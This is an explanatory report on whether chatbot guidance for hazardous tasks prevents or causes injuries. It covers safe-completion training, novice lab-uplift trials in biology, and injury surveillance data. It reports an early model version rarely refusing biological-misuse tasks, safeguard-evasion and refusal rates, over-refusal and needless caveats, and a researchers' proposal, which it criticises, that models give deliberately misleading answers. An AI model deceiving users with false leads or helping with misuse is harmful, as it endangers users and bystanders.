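Most such accidents are small compared with an epidemic, but they can lead to a liver transplant or death. In Canada, the Electrical Safety Authority says that deaths from a type of improvised home electrical project are becoming more frequent, and warns against relying on online videos and articles. The number of users also matters. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to the *eClinicalMedicine* editorial. If bad advice seriously injured one in a million of them each week, it would injure about 12,000 people a year, roughly the toll of the imaginary weapon in the previous section. Nobody has measured the true rate, and it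 could be far lower. Some of those people would also have been hurt by whatever they relied on instead. The calculation is a reason to count the injuries but shouldn't be treated as an estimate of how many there are.

Calling the harm from a failed attempt "self-inflicted" is often wrong, because it can fall on people who did not choose the risk, such as the patient with the misplaced electrode, the child who takes a parent's tablets or the next person to use the extension cord. HSE's *Man handed suspended sentence after illegal boiler replacement risks carbon monoxide leak* (2026) describes a similar case, although AI played no part in it. Homeowners in Britain paid a fitter who was not registered to do gas work to replace a boiler and flue, and he did it so badly that there was an immediate danger of carbon monoxide leaking into their home.

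Even people who hurt only themselves may not have knowingly accepted the risk. In the survey reported by Electrical Times, 15% of people did not realize that faulty gas or electrical work could cause serious injury or death. People who don't know about a danger can't weigh it if the instructions don't mention it. The objection that users accepted the risk is stronger when a chatbot gives a clear warning and the user keeps rephrasing the question until the warning disappears. That user bears much more of the blame, which might well decide a lawsuit, but the injury is just as severe.

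## The view that fuller guidance prevents more injuries than it causes

A refusal protects people only if they then give up the task, and many will search elsewhere, ask a friend or guess. For them, a good answer with warnings and instructions on when to stop may be safer than either a refusal or a partial answer that only helps them start.

The idea comes from harm reduction in public health, which Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, describe as limiting the damage from risky behavior without necessarily stopping it. Harm reduction began mainly as a response to drug use, with measures such as needle exchanges to prevent HIV. Moëll and Sand Aronsson apply it to chatbots in medicine, arguing that patients and clinicians will use them anyway and that a ban risks driving this use underground. But much of their advice is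 about teaching people to check a chatbot's answers, which is different from having the chatbot tell them more.

An example with invented figures shows what the argument depends on. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a job that is risky but has a harmless aim.

| Invented figures, 100 people who ask | Refusal | Partial answer | Full answer with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who go ahead | 60 | 80 | 80 |
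| Injury rate per attempt | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Injuries | 3 | 4 | 2.4 |

Here the full answer leads to the fewest injuries and the partial answer to the most. But if fewer than 48 people went ahead after a refusal, refusing would lead to the fewest. And an answer that cuts the injury rate per attempt by only a fifth no longer reduces total injuries once attempts rise by a quarter.

### What drug services have found

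Drug harm reduction offers some of the best evidence, although most programs combine information with supplies, which makes the effect of the information hard to isolate. *Opioid overdose rates and implementation of overdose education and nasal naloxone distribution in Massachusetts* (Walley et al., 2013) studied 19 communities. Local programs taught people to recognize and respond to an overdose, and gave them naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Compared with communities without a program, overdose death rates were 27% lower where up to 100 people per 100,000 had enrolled, and 46% lower where more had. Hospital visits for opioid problems did not change significantly, which is weak evidence that the programs did not increase opioid use, since hospital visits measure use only indirectly. The programs were also not randomly assigned to communities.

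Drug checking comes closer to a test of information alone. *Fentanyl test strips as an opioid overdose prevention strategy* (Peiper et al., 2019) reports a survey of 125 people at a North Carolina syringe program that handed out strips for detecting fentanyl, a very potent opioid. 43% said they had changed how they used drugs, and people whose test was positive were much more likely to say so. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't measure whether overdoses fell.

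Most research on needle exchanges finds no increase in drug use, but some economists have found signs of one. Doleac and Mukherjee, in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), compared US states as they made naloxone easier to get. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, and no fall in deaths. Critics replied that passing a law doesn't by itself supply naloxone, so the study may not have measured the drug's effect. Packham's *Syringe exchange programs and harm reduction* (2022) found that new exchanges cut HIV diagnoses by up to 18% but increased opioid-related deaths.

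On balance, this evidence supports giving training and supplies to people who already take a risk. It applies much less to chatbots. Drug services mostly reach people who already use drugs, while a chatbot will answer someone who was only curious, so a chatbot could increase the number of attempts much more.

Chatbots may reach some people whom services don't. According to Drummond, some people say they ask AI about illegal drugs because they think it is anonymous. She says they are mistaken because many companies store the conversations, and adds that her poison center keeps calls confidential. Still, if a chatbot refuses to answer, someone worried about anonymity may not call a poison center instead.

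### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI moved away from plain refusals in August 2025, when it introduced "safe-completion" training with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the company had previously trained models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. The paper describes two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. An older model, o3, answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one. In response to the neutral request, GPT-5 withheld the details but referred the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals, and offered to draft questions for suppliers.

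The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that reason about OpenAI's safety policy and then take one of three approaches:

- answer directly, if the request is harmless;
- give general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the subject;
- decline, with a brief reason and some alternatives, if no part of the request can be met safely.

In the second stage, the model tries out answers and receives a reward for each:

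r = h × s

Here s is a safety score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer follows the policy and 0 means a severe or definite violation. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked, or by helping indirectly through a clear explanation and useful alternatives.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a complete but plainly dangerous answer gets h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of zero. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a refusal with good alternatives might earn 0.6. The older method rewarded the model for refusing correctly, so the model had less reason to look for something useful to add.

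OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. For illegal activity, the test is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work. If the user states a clear intention to hurt someone, the model should withhold even information that the policy would normally allow.

### Milder failures, as judged from the text

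Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, generating four answers to each and using an AI model to grade them. They first compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. It was also more helpful. On malicious requests, where it gave cautions and alternatives instead of a bare refusal, it scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. However, it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity.

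They then compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. The models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole gap.

To measure how bad the remaining failures were, Yuan and colleagues asked a model to rate each answer's harmfulness as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. The grader did not see OpenAI's policy. On 620 requests related to biological risk, it rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers moderate or high, against 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they measure how serious failures were when they occurred.

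Human reviewers broadly agreed. They judged answers to 2,000 requests about illegal activity without seeing the policy, and rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%, with the rest tied.

This is decent evidence that the training produces less dangerous text. It can't show whether fuller answers prevent injuries, because nobody tracked what happened to the users. The requests concerned illegal activity, sexual content, hate and private information, so the study wasn't aimed at ordinary household accidents. A refusal also counts as safe in these tests, even if the person then goes ahead and gets hurt. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a public summary of the work, calls refusing the fireworks request unhelpful to someone with a real display to fix, but doesn't claim that the refusal would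 injure anyone.

### The missing step

Safe-completion training can itself produce incomplete guidance, since it teaches a model to give general advice and withhold operational detail. That makes sense if the user might be planning an attack. But if the user has a harmless aim and will go ahead regardless, the withheld detail may be what would have prevented an injury. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 answered that the manufacturer's figures determine the safety margins. A user who looks up those figures or hires a professional is better off than with an improvised calculation, but one who does neither has some general advice without the figures.

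Yuan and colleagues' helpfulness scale doesn't settle this. An answer that only teaches the user about safety scores 2 out of 4, while one that partly addresses the request scores 3, even if it leaves out the step that mattered. The training reward does account for the user's well-being, but Yuan and colleagues didn't separately report whether answers left out necessary warnings.

Another approach changes what a refusal contains but not when the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to do this by making refusals more explanatory and constructive. In principle, this could give people a reason to stop and something safer to try, without helping them partway through the task. It would still do little for people who would carry on anyway.

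### What later models changed

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5's faster version handled requests for illegal advice significantly better than GPT-4o, and attributed the improvement to safe-completion training. The same version did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual-exploitation failures to be low severity.

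By September 2026, OpenAI's main measure in these tests had become the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every one of these safety evaluations. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases, so the scores don't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Removing needless caveats should help people notice the important ones, provided the model can tell them apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in October, also have separate sections on safe completions.

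OpenAI is most openly in favor of giving people information when the subject is health. Astra's card describes chatbots as a way for consumers to understand their health better. On HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. The test deducts points for answers longer than 2,000 characters, because a long answer can earn more credit without being more useful. Fuller guidance needn't mean more text, since someone with the wrong pills may need only a phone number.

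### The woman who took the wrong medicine

In 2026, Rutgers Health described the case of a 32-year-old pregnant woman who accidentally took her husband's antidepressant and asked an AI platform what to do. The platform told her to call the Poison Help line and didn't offer a diagnosis or treatment. Within minutes she was talking to specialists at the New Jersey Poison Control Center, who considered the medicine, the stage of her pregnancy and her other circumstances before deciding on the next steps. Diane Calello, the center's medical director, praised the platform for recognizing that it could not give her the individual assessment she needed.

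The case supports a modest version of the view. The chatbot held back medical advice but still told the woman what to do next, which a refusal would not have done. The referral worked because free expert help was immediately available, and few other hazardous tasks have similar help. About nine in ten poison exposures at home can be managed there, according to Rutgers Health's *Experts at the New Jersey Poison Control Center Urge Families*, so calling a poison center can also prevent a needless hospital trip.

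This is still a single case, and a poison center had good reason to publicize it. The account omits the platform and the outcome for the woman and her pregnancy. Calello was also the senior author of a study, reported in Rutgers' *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids*, which found that many of the emergency visits it examined involved children who could have stayed at home. Her colleague McLoughlin concluded that families should not rely on AI-generated answers. The two positions are compatible if the chatbot's role is to get people to call a poison center, although the French poison centers' experience shows that a chatbot can do this too readily.

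### Where OpenAI draws the line

The argument for fuller guidance is strongest when completing the task harms nobody. With a mass-casualty weapon, even a tiny rise in the success rate could cancel out the benefit of preventing every accident.

OpenAI accepts this limit. Yuan and colleagues say that most high-risk biology questions are ambiguous, and that the model should answer them at a high level while withholding details that would materially help someone cause harm. This leaves some legitimate researchers with less than they asked for. For prohibited help with hacking, OpenAI strengthened refusals instead. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also refuses a wider range of ambiguous requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

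Training alone doesn't always stop a model from helping with misuse. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused a biological-misuse task when its external filters were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

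OpenAI also sets stricter limits for users it believes are under 18, including on dangerous activities. Teenagers may be among the people most likely to try these activities even without guidance, so a strict harm-reduction argument could favor telling them more. But they may also be easier to encourage to take part, and OpenAI gives that risk more weight in its rules.

Advice about what to do after an injury or exposure largely avoids this conflict. Telling someone to leave the area and call emergency services could make a failed attempt less harmful but would do almost nothing to help them complete it. Knowing that help is available might still make some people more willing to take the risk, the same worry Doleac and Mukherjee raised about naloxone.

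## How far novices get with AI help before they fail

All three views depend on where attempts stop. Few people will be hurt if novices get confused and give up early whatever a chatbot tells them, but more may be hurt if novices get most of the way with its help and then get stuck. The best evidence comes from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which recorded how far each of the 153 novices got as well as who finished. The trial ran in mid-2025, so its results describe models that are now well out of date.

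### Eight weeks at the bench

The participants were adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates and half had backgrounds in biological subjects, so they were not representative of the general public. They worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA.

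Hong and colleagues gave participants a goal for each task but no method. They had to work out how to do the task, what equipment to use, and which items to request from an inventory that included some they didn't need. They could try each task as many times as they liked.

Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The internet group could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked AI tools, email and chat. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before the random assignment.

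The staff who measured the samples did not know which group each one came from. Participants labeled their samples with secret codes, two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected them, and the staff received them mixed together. This blinding guards against a scorer who expects AI to help and so gives borderline samples from the AI group the benefit of the doubt.

### Almost everyone failed

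Four of the 77 people with AI models finished all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine finishers are too few to tell whether models helped or hindered. People with models finished at 0.79 times the rate of people without them, but one more finisher in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models may have cut the completion rate to about a quarter of what it would have been or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

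Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, but far fewer did. At the rate they observed, they calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. If models had raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would probably have missed it.

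Finishing also seems to have depended heavily on the person. In the internet group, 18% succeeded at assembling DNA, 12% produced the virus, and 6.6% did both and also kept their cells alive. If the successes had been spread at random, only about 2% would have done even the first two, so the same few people must have done well at all three tasks. The model group shows the same clustering. Scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted success at keeping cells alive, but heavier use of the models didn't clearly predict it.

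The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. This difference just missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. The best estimate is that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Still, the result fits a modest benefit better than either no benefit or a very large one.

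### Getting further without finishing

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues had set a milestone for each task. Most of these came late in the work, so they could not separate someone who got halfway from someone who never began. The researchers therefore also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, starting with whether a person began at all. More of the model group started tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, counts 17 steps, with the model group ahead on 16.)

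The score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems because the comparisons overlap. Someone who starts well on a task is counted again at every later step they reach, so the 22 comparisons are closer to four, one for each task, and the same people took part in all four. On the planned milestones, the model group was ahead on three and level on the fourth, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For each task, the researchers estimated a probability between 81% and 96% that models helped people get further, which is good evidence of a real effect but not proof.

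Working back from the published rates to numbers of people shows where they got stuck.

| Task | Group | Reached the milestone | Finished the task | Stopped in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping cells alive | Internet (76) | 49 | 42 | 7 |
| Keeping cells alive | With models (77) | 58 | 53 | 5 |
| Assembling DNA | Internet (76) | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Assembling DNA | With models (77) | 22 | 12 | 10 |
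| Measuring RNA | Internet (76) | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Measuring RNA | With models (77) | 14 | 8 | 6 |

The table leaves out virus production because its milestone was not a true halfway point. The researchers measured the milestone differently from success, and they loosened the criterion for success after the trial ended, though before they knew who had been in which group. As a result, 14 people with models passed the final test but only 10 reached the milestone.

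Assembling DNA is the clearest case of partial uplift. Four more people reached the milestone with models than without, but two fewer finished. Keeping cells alive looks like ordinary uplift, since most of the extra people who reached the milestone went on to finish. The numbers are so small that chance could explain any one of these gaps, but they suggest that partial uplift describes some tasks better than others, even with the same people and models.

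The result also depends on what the evaluator counts. In this trial, U, the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, is 0.79 for finishing the core tasks, 1.25 for keeping cells alive and 1.97 for reaching the RNA milestone. An evaluator could truthfully report that AI made novices perform slightly worse or that it nearly doubled their performance.

The DNA task may show how people can get further without getting better at the work. Participants with models sent their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they chose the correct materials at about the same rate. The models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong suppliers. People who get a quick, confident answer can start without the reading they would otherwise have done first. Here a wrong start wasted only time and supplies, but on a hazardous task the skipped reading might have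 included a safety warning.

The eight-week limit may also make the uplift look more partial than it was. Hong and colleagues point out that people who reach the later steps may be more likely to succeed eventually, so some of the ten who stalled between the DNA milestone and the end might have finished with another month. People working at home or planning an attack would not have to stop after 39 sessions. But participants earned an hourly wage for attending, and many unpaid people would have quit much earlier.

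### A laboratory designed to be safe

These results do not show that the model group was in more danger. Everyone completed safety training beforehand, and according to Active Site, trained safety officers watched the participants throughout. The researchers chose low-risk materials and designed the tasks to have no chemical or biological connection to one another, so the people who got furthest did not get any closer to something that could hurt them.

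Hong and colleagues don't say in their paper or its appendices whether any accidents occurred. Even a complete list of spills and cuts would reveal little about hazardous tasks, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain or improvise anything.

The step counts can still give a rough idea of exposure, meaning how many people would reach a dangerous stage if there were one. Suppose a hazardous task had the same dropout pattern as assembling DNA, with the danger just past the milestone. About 24% of people without AI would reach it, compared with 29% of people with AI. If one in ten of those were then hurt (an invented rate), injuries would rise from 2.4 to 2.9 per 100 people, a much smaller increase than the tripling in the earlier invented example of a task with one dangerous stage. The true difference in exposure could be zero or a doubling. The calculation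 also depends on the advice being equally safe in both groups, and it leaves out people who would never have tried without a chatbot.

In the trial's surveys, people with models became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource. These results are more reassuring, because experience seems to have taught the model group some caution. But that group learned it through weeks of harmless failures, and someone trying a dangerous task for the first time might fail in a way that causes harm.

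### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The trial's results by task don't fit very well with the idea that the models gave good instructions but novices lacked the practical skill to follow them. That reading would support the argument, described earlier, that tacit knowledge is what keeps most people from making a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues had expected keeping cells alive to be hard because it depends on careful handling and a trained eye. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and models appear to have helped most on that task. They didn't help people finish the DNA task at all, even though much of its difficulty lies in choosing the right sequences and supplies.

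*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research organizations SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended both the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way of joining them.

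These errors of commission probably stopped some people from finishing. In terms of weapons risk, the errors were fortunate because they wasted effort without creating a hazard.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that newer models gave more accurate advice, and that a 2026 model got both of those DNA choices right. If wrong answers held novices back, some of the partial uplift seen in 2025 should turn into completed work with current models. That would be welcome for repairs and student experiments, but alarming if the task were an attack. Better advice is only indirect evidence of this, because participants would still have had to recognize it, act on it and carry out the physical work, and the reanalysis could not test any of those steps.

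### Why novices do better on a screen

Novices gained far more from AI when they only had to produce an answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer ("in silico"). Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and alternated between working with models and with the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and usually did one coding or long problem-solving task each, in one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

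Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI. The improvement is large, but even with the models these novices got most of the problems wrong.

Zhang and colleagues could compare novices who used models with experts who had only the internet on four sets of problems, and the novices did better on three. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison isn't quite equal. The models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. The novices sometimes made the answers worse, perhaps by trusting their own judgment when they should have trusted the model.

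The two trials used models of about the same age, so newer technology doesn't explain the gap between them. The main difference is what participants had to produce. In the computer trial, they could submit text that a model had written, and the longer, more list-like answers suggest that many did. In the laboratory trial, correct text wasn't enough, because participants had to produce living cells or a working piece of DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which reviews both results, likewise concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

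The scoring widens the gap further. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many separate questions, so a person who got one right and the next wrong still earned partial credit. Hong and colleagues required three successes from the same person. One mistake in a long task can undo every step before it. If a model helps novices with several steps but not the one they are most likely to fail, they will make progress, but few will finish.

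Models didn't help on one set of problems in the computer trial, which was about designing work with viruses. Participants with models scored 0.53 on average, and those without scored 0.58. The participants had been given a published paper containing the key information, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that models would have been most useful for finding that paper. If they are right, someone who already has good written instructions gains less from a chatbot than someone who still has to find them. However, the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is hard to interpret.

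### Confident and wrong

Nobody could be injured in the computer trial, but it recorded how confident people were in their answers. People with models were more confident at every stage. When they said they were 100% sure, their answers earned about 45% of the available marks, compared with 35% for people without models. Their confidence was somewhat more justified than the other group's, but they were still badly overconfident.

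Misplaced certainty lowers the score on a written test, but in a hazardous task it can lead someone to go ahead where a doubtful person would have stopped to check. Nobody in the trial had to make that choice, so it can't show how many would have gone ahead. But if AI makes more people feel ready, accidents could rise even though each attempt is safer.

Checking the models' answers helped less than one might hope. Zhang and colleagues report that 83% of participants who had access to models tried to verify what they were told, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice who gets conflicting answers from two models knows that something is wrong but may be unable to tell which answer is safe.

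Nearly 90% of participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues warn that wider access to expertise could lead to deliberate misuse and to harm from "well-intentioned but insufficiently cautious individuals". Uplift studies rarely mention such people.

They then make a suggestion that could put such people at risk. They observe that plausible but misleading answers are often more effective than refusals, because a refusal is easy to recognize and sends a determined person elsewhere, while a false lead wastes their time. That may be true of a problem on a screen, but in physical work a false lead is a deliberate error of commission, and the person who follows it could be a student with an innocent question or an attacker whose neighbors could also be hurt. The suggestion only makes sense as a safety measure if following the false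 lead is harmless, and a model could only establish that by predicting what a stranger might do with the wrong answer.

### Smaller laboratory studies

The ten-person pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos suggests larger gains. Employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein, a three-day task. Five had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT with o1, a model that predates those in the Boston trial. On the first attempt, one of the five without AI got through all three days, compared with three of the five with AI. After a second attempt, the totals were three without AI and four with it.

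A laboratory test then detected the protein in samples from two of the five people without AI and three of the five with it. One other person in each group had completed every stage but made no detectable protein. With groups this small, we can learn almost nothing from a difference of one person. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so that everyone would attempt as much of the task as possible. This was sensible for a pilot, but it means the completion rates partly reflect human help.

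While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear, but it repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The problem seemed to go away when they switched to o1. A beginner can't be expected to know which buttons a machine should have, and on more dangerous equipment an invented control could lead someone to improvise. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage, which would be a better guide to danger than counting how many people finish.

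Other small studies have produced conflicting results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists an eight-person laboratory study by Anthropic in 2025 that found no evidence of uplift. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that novices "can succeed" at difficult laboratory work with help from a language model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also found models much more helpful than PhD-level experts for troubleshooting experiments.

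According to the same article, AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with the internet alone. Because this result concerns written plans, which AISI checked against real laboratory work, it is more comparable to the computer trial than to the count of finishers in Boston. The finding that novices "can succeed" shows that some did, but not how many would have succeeded without help. Hong and colleagues cite AISI's report among earlier studies that were either very small or short. AISI's findings may still be correct, since good advice should help most on a short task with one difficult step, and the Boston participants also did best on the task with the most routine instructions.

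### What newer models might change

All of these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and no finished laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to be public yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small exercise in which novices spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a virus. The exercise compared Reflection's model with a rival one, so it didn't measure uplift over using the internet alone, and no one tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

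Outside biology, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial of 157 people that tested less skilled participants on cybersecurity challenges from September 2025 to January 2026. The trial may help show whether partial progress is common in other kinds of long task, but not how often failure injures people.

Forecasts are the other evidence about what a repeat would find, and they have a poor record here. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the Boston trial before the results were released. The group included virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% would finish without models and 27% with them. Virologists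 were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they do this work every day and forget how hard it is to begin.

After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the model group to finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures could easily be too low. The forecasters had first assumed that high scores on biology tests would carry over to lab work, and they may have overcorrected after being wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that advice had improved, which is a reason to expect a rise of more than two percentage points, though no one knows how much more.

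Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned how few novices had finished. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which models raised completion fivefold, to 25%. The question covered accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, so part of this risk could come from attempts that go wrong. But the forecasters were responding only to completion rates. Parry and colleagues did not ask what they would conclude if completion stayed at 5% while twice as many novices reached the last stage.

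One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), proposes running such trials about every six months. Companies launched four new frontier models while the Boston trial was under way, so a single trial goes out of date before it can be published. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but most of the cost is fixed, and adding another model once participants are in place is fairly easy. According to METR, it is harder to read through hundreds of pages of conversation to find where the models gave wrong advice. Checking whether that advice was also dangerous would require the same reading.

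## How often following online instructions ends in injury

The laboratory trials kept novices away from anything that could hurt them, so evidence about injuries has to come from people who tried things at home. Some who followed online instructions went to an emergency room or called a poison center, and the United States has a large national system for collecting each kind of case. Both systems are much better at recording what hurt someone than where the person got the idea, and neither includes people who did the same thing and were fine.

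### From a few hospitals to a national estimate

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) runs the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects cases from a sample of hospital emergency departments. According to *Modernization or Misstep* (Griffin, 2026), a coordinator at each hospital reads the day's emergency records and picks out the injuries that meet the system's criteria. The coordinator then enters details such as the patient's age, a code for the product or activity involved, and a brief account of the accident.

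Each hospital in the sample represents others of its type. CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* (2025) gives the numbers needed to calculate the basic weight of a case, which is the total number of hospitals of that type divided by the number of them in the sample.

| Type of hospital | In the US | In the sample | Each case counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's | 65 | 8 | 8.1 |
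| Small | 2,984 | 43 | 69.4 |
| Medium | 860 | 26 | 33.1 |
| Large | 528 | 12 | 44.0 |
| Very large | 286 | 11 | 26.0 |

Suppose the system recorded two burns at small hospitals and three at children's hospitals. The national estimate would be (2 × 69.4) + (3 × 8.1), or about 163 burns. CPSC also adjusts the weights for changes in the number of emergency visits and for hospitals that stop reporting. If only 30 of the 43 small hospitals reported in a given month, each case from those 30 would count as about 99.

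This sampling method works well for common injuries but badly for rare ones. If small hospitals across the country treated 60 people a year for some new kind of accident, the sample would on average include fewer than one of them. The sample also misses anyone who dies at home without reaching an emergency room. CPSC collects death certificates, coroners' reports and news articles separately, but these don't come from a random sample, so it can't weight them the same way.

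### Calls to poison centers

The National Poison Data System pools the cases from all 53 US poison centers, so its counts need no statistical weighting. America's Poison Centers' *News & Alerts* (2026) reports 2,092,689 human exposures for 2024. An exposure means someone swallowed, inhaled or touched something that worried them or somebody else, and many exposures do no harm.

The system counts only people someone contacts a poison center about, so the number of recorded cases can change with people's habits even if the number of people poisoned stays the same. In 2013 the centers received 9.3% fewer calls than the year before, mostly because far fewer people asked them to identify a medicine. According to Safety+Health's *Poison control centers*, the centers' association thought online searches had probably contributed. Chatbots could reduce calls in the same way, or increase them, as seems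 to have happened in France.

### Where the instructions came from

Neither system routinely records whether someone was following a video, a website or a chatbot. The poison data consist mainly of coded answers about the substance, the reason for the exposure and the outcome. NEISS also includes a brief written account, but CDC's *About Nonfatal Injury Data* explains that the people who write it copy what doctors and nurses put in the record without interpreting it. A chatbot will therefore appear only if the patient mentioned it and a doctor or nurse recorded it.

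Researchers can search these accounts for details that have no code. CPSC's *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) Archived Annual Data* gives the example of searching for people who hurt themselves while eating on a bicycle. A search for chatbot names would work the same way, but it would give only a minimum count of cases.

CPSC can also call or visit people to ask how an accident happened, and an interviewer could easily ask about instructions. But of the roughly 450,000 product injuries that NEISS records in a year, CPSC selects about 7,000 for investigation and completes about 750 investigations, or one for every 600 injuries.

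### Cuts and a redesign

From 2000 to 2025, CPSC and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran an expanded version of NEISS that covered all injuries, including those that involved no consumer product. It ended amid layoffs and budget cuts at CDC. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) warned at the time that CPSC might fail to detect new hazards. Griffin, who writes for the same group, adds that one in five of CPSC's career staff left in the first 16 months of President Trump's second term.

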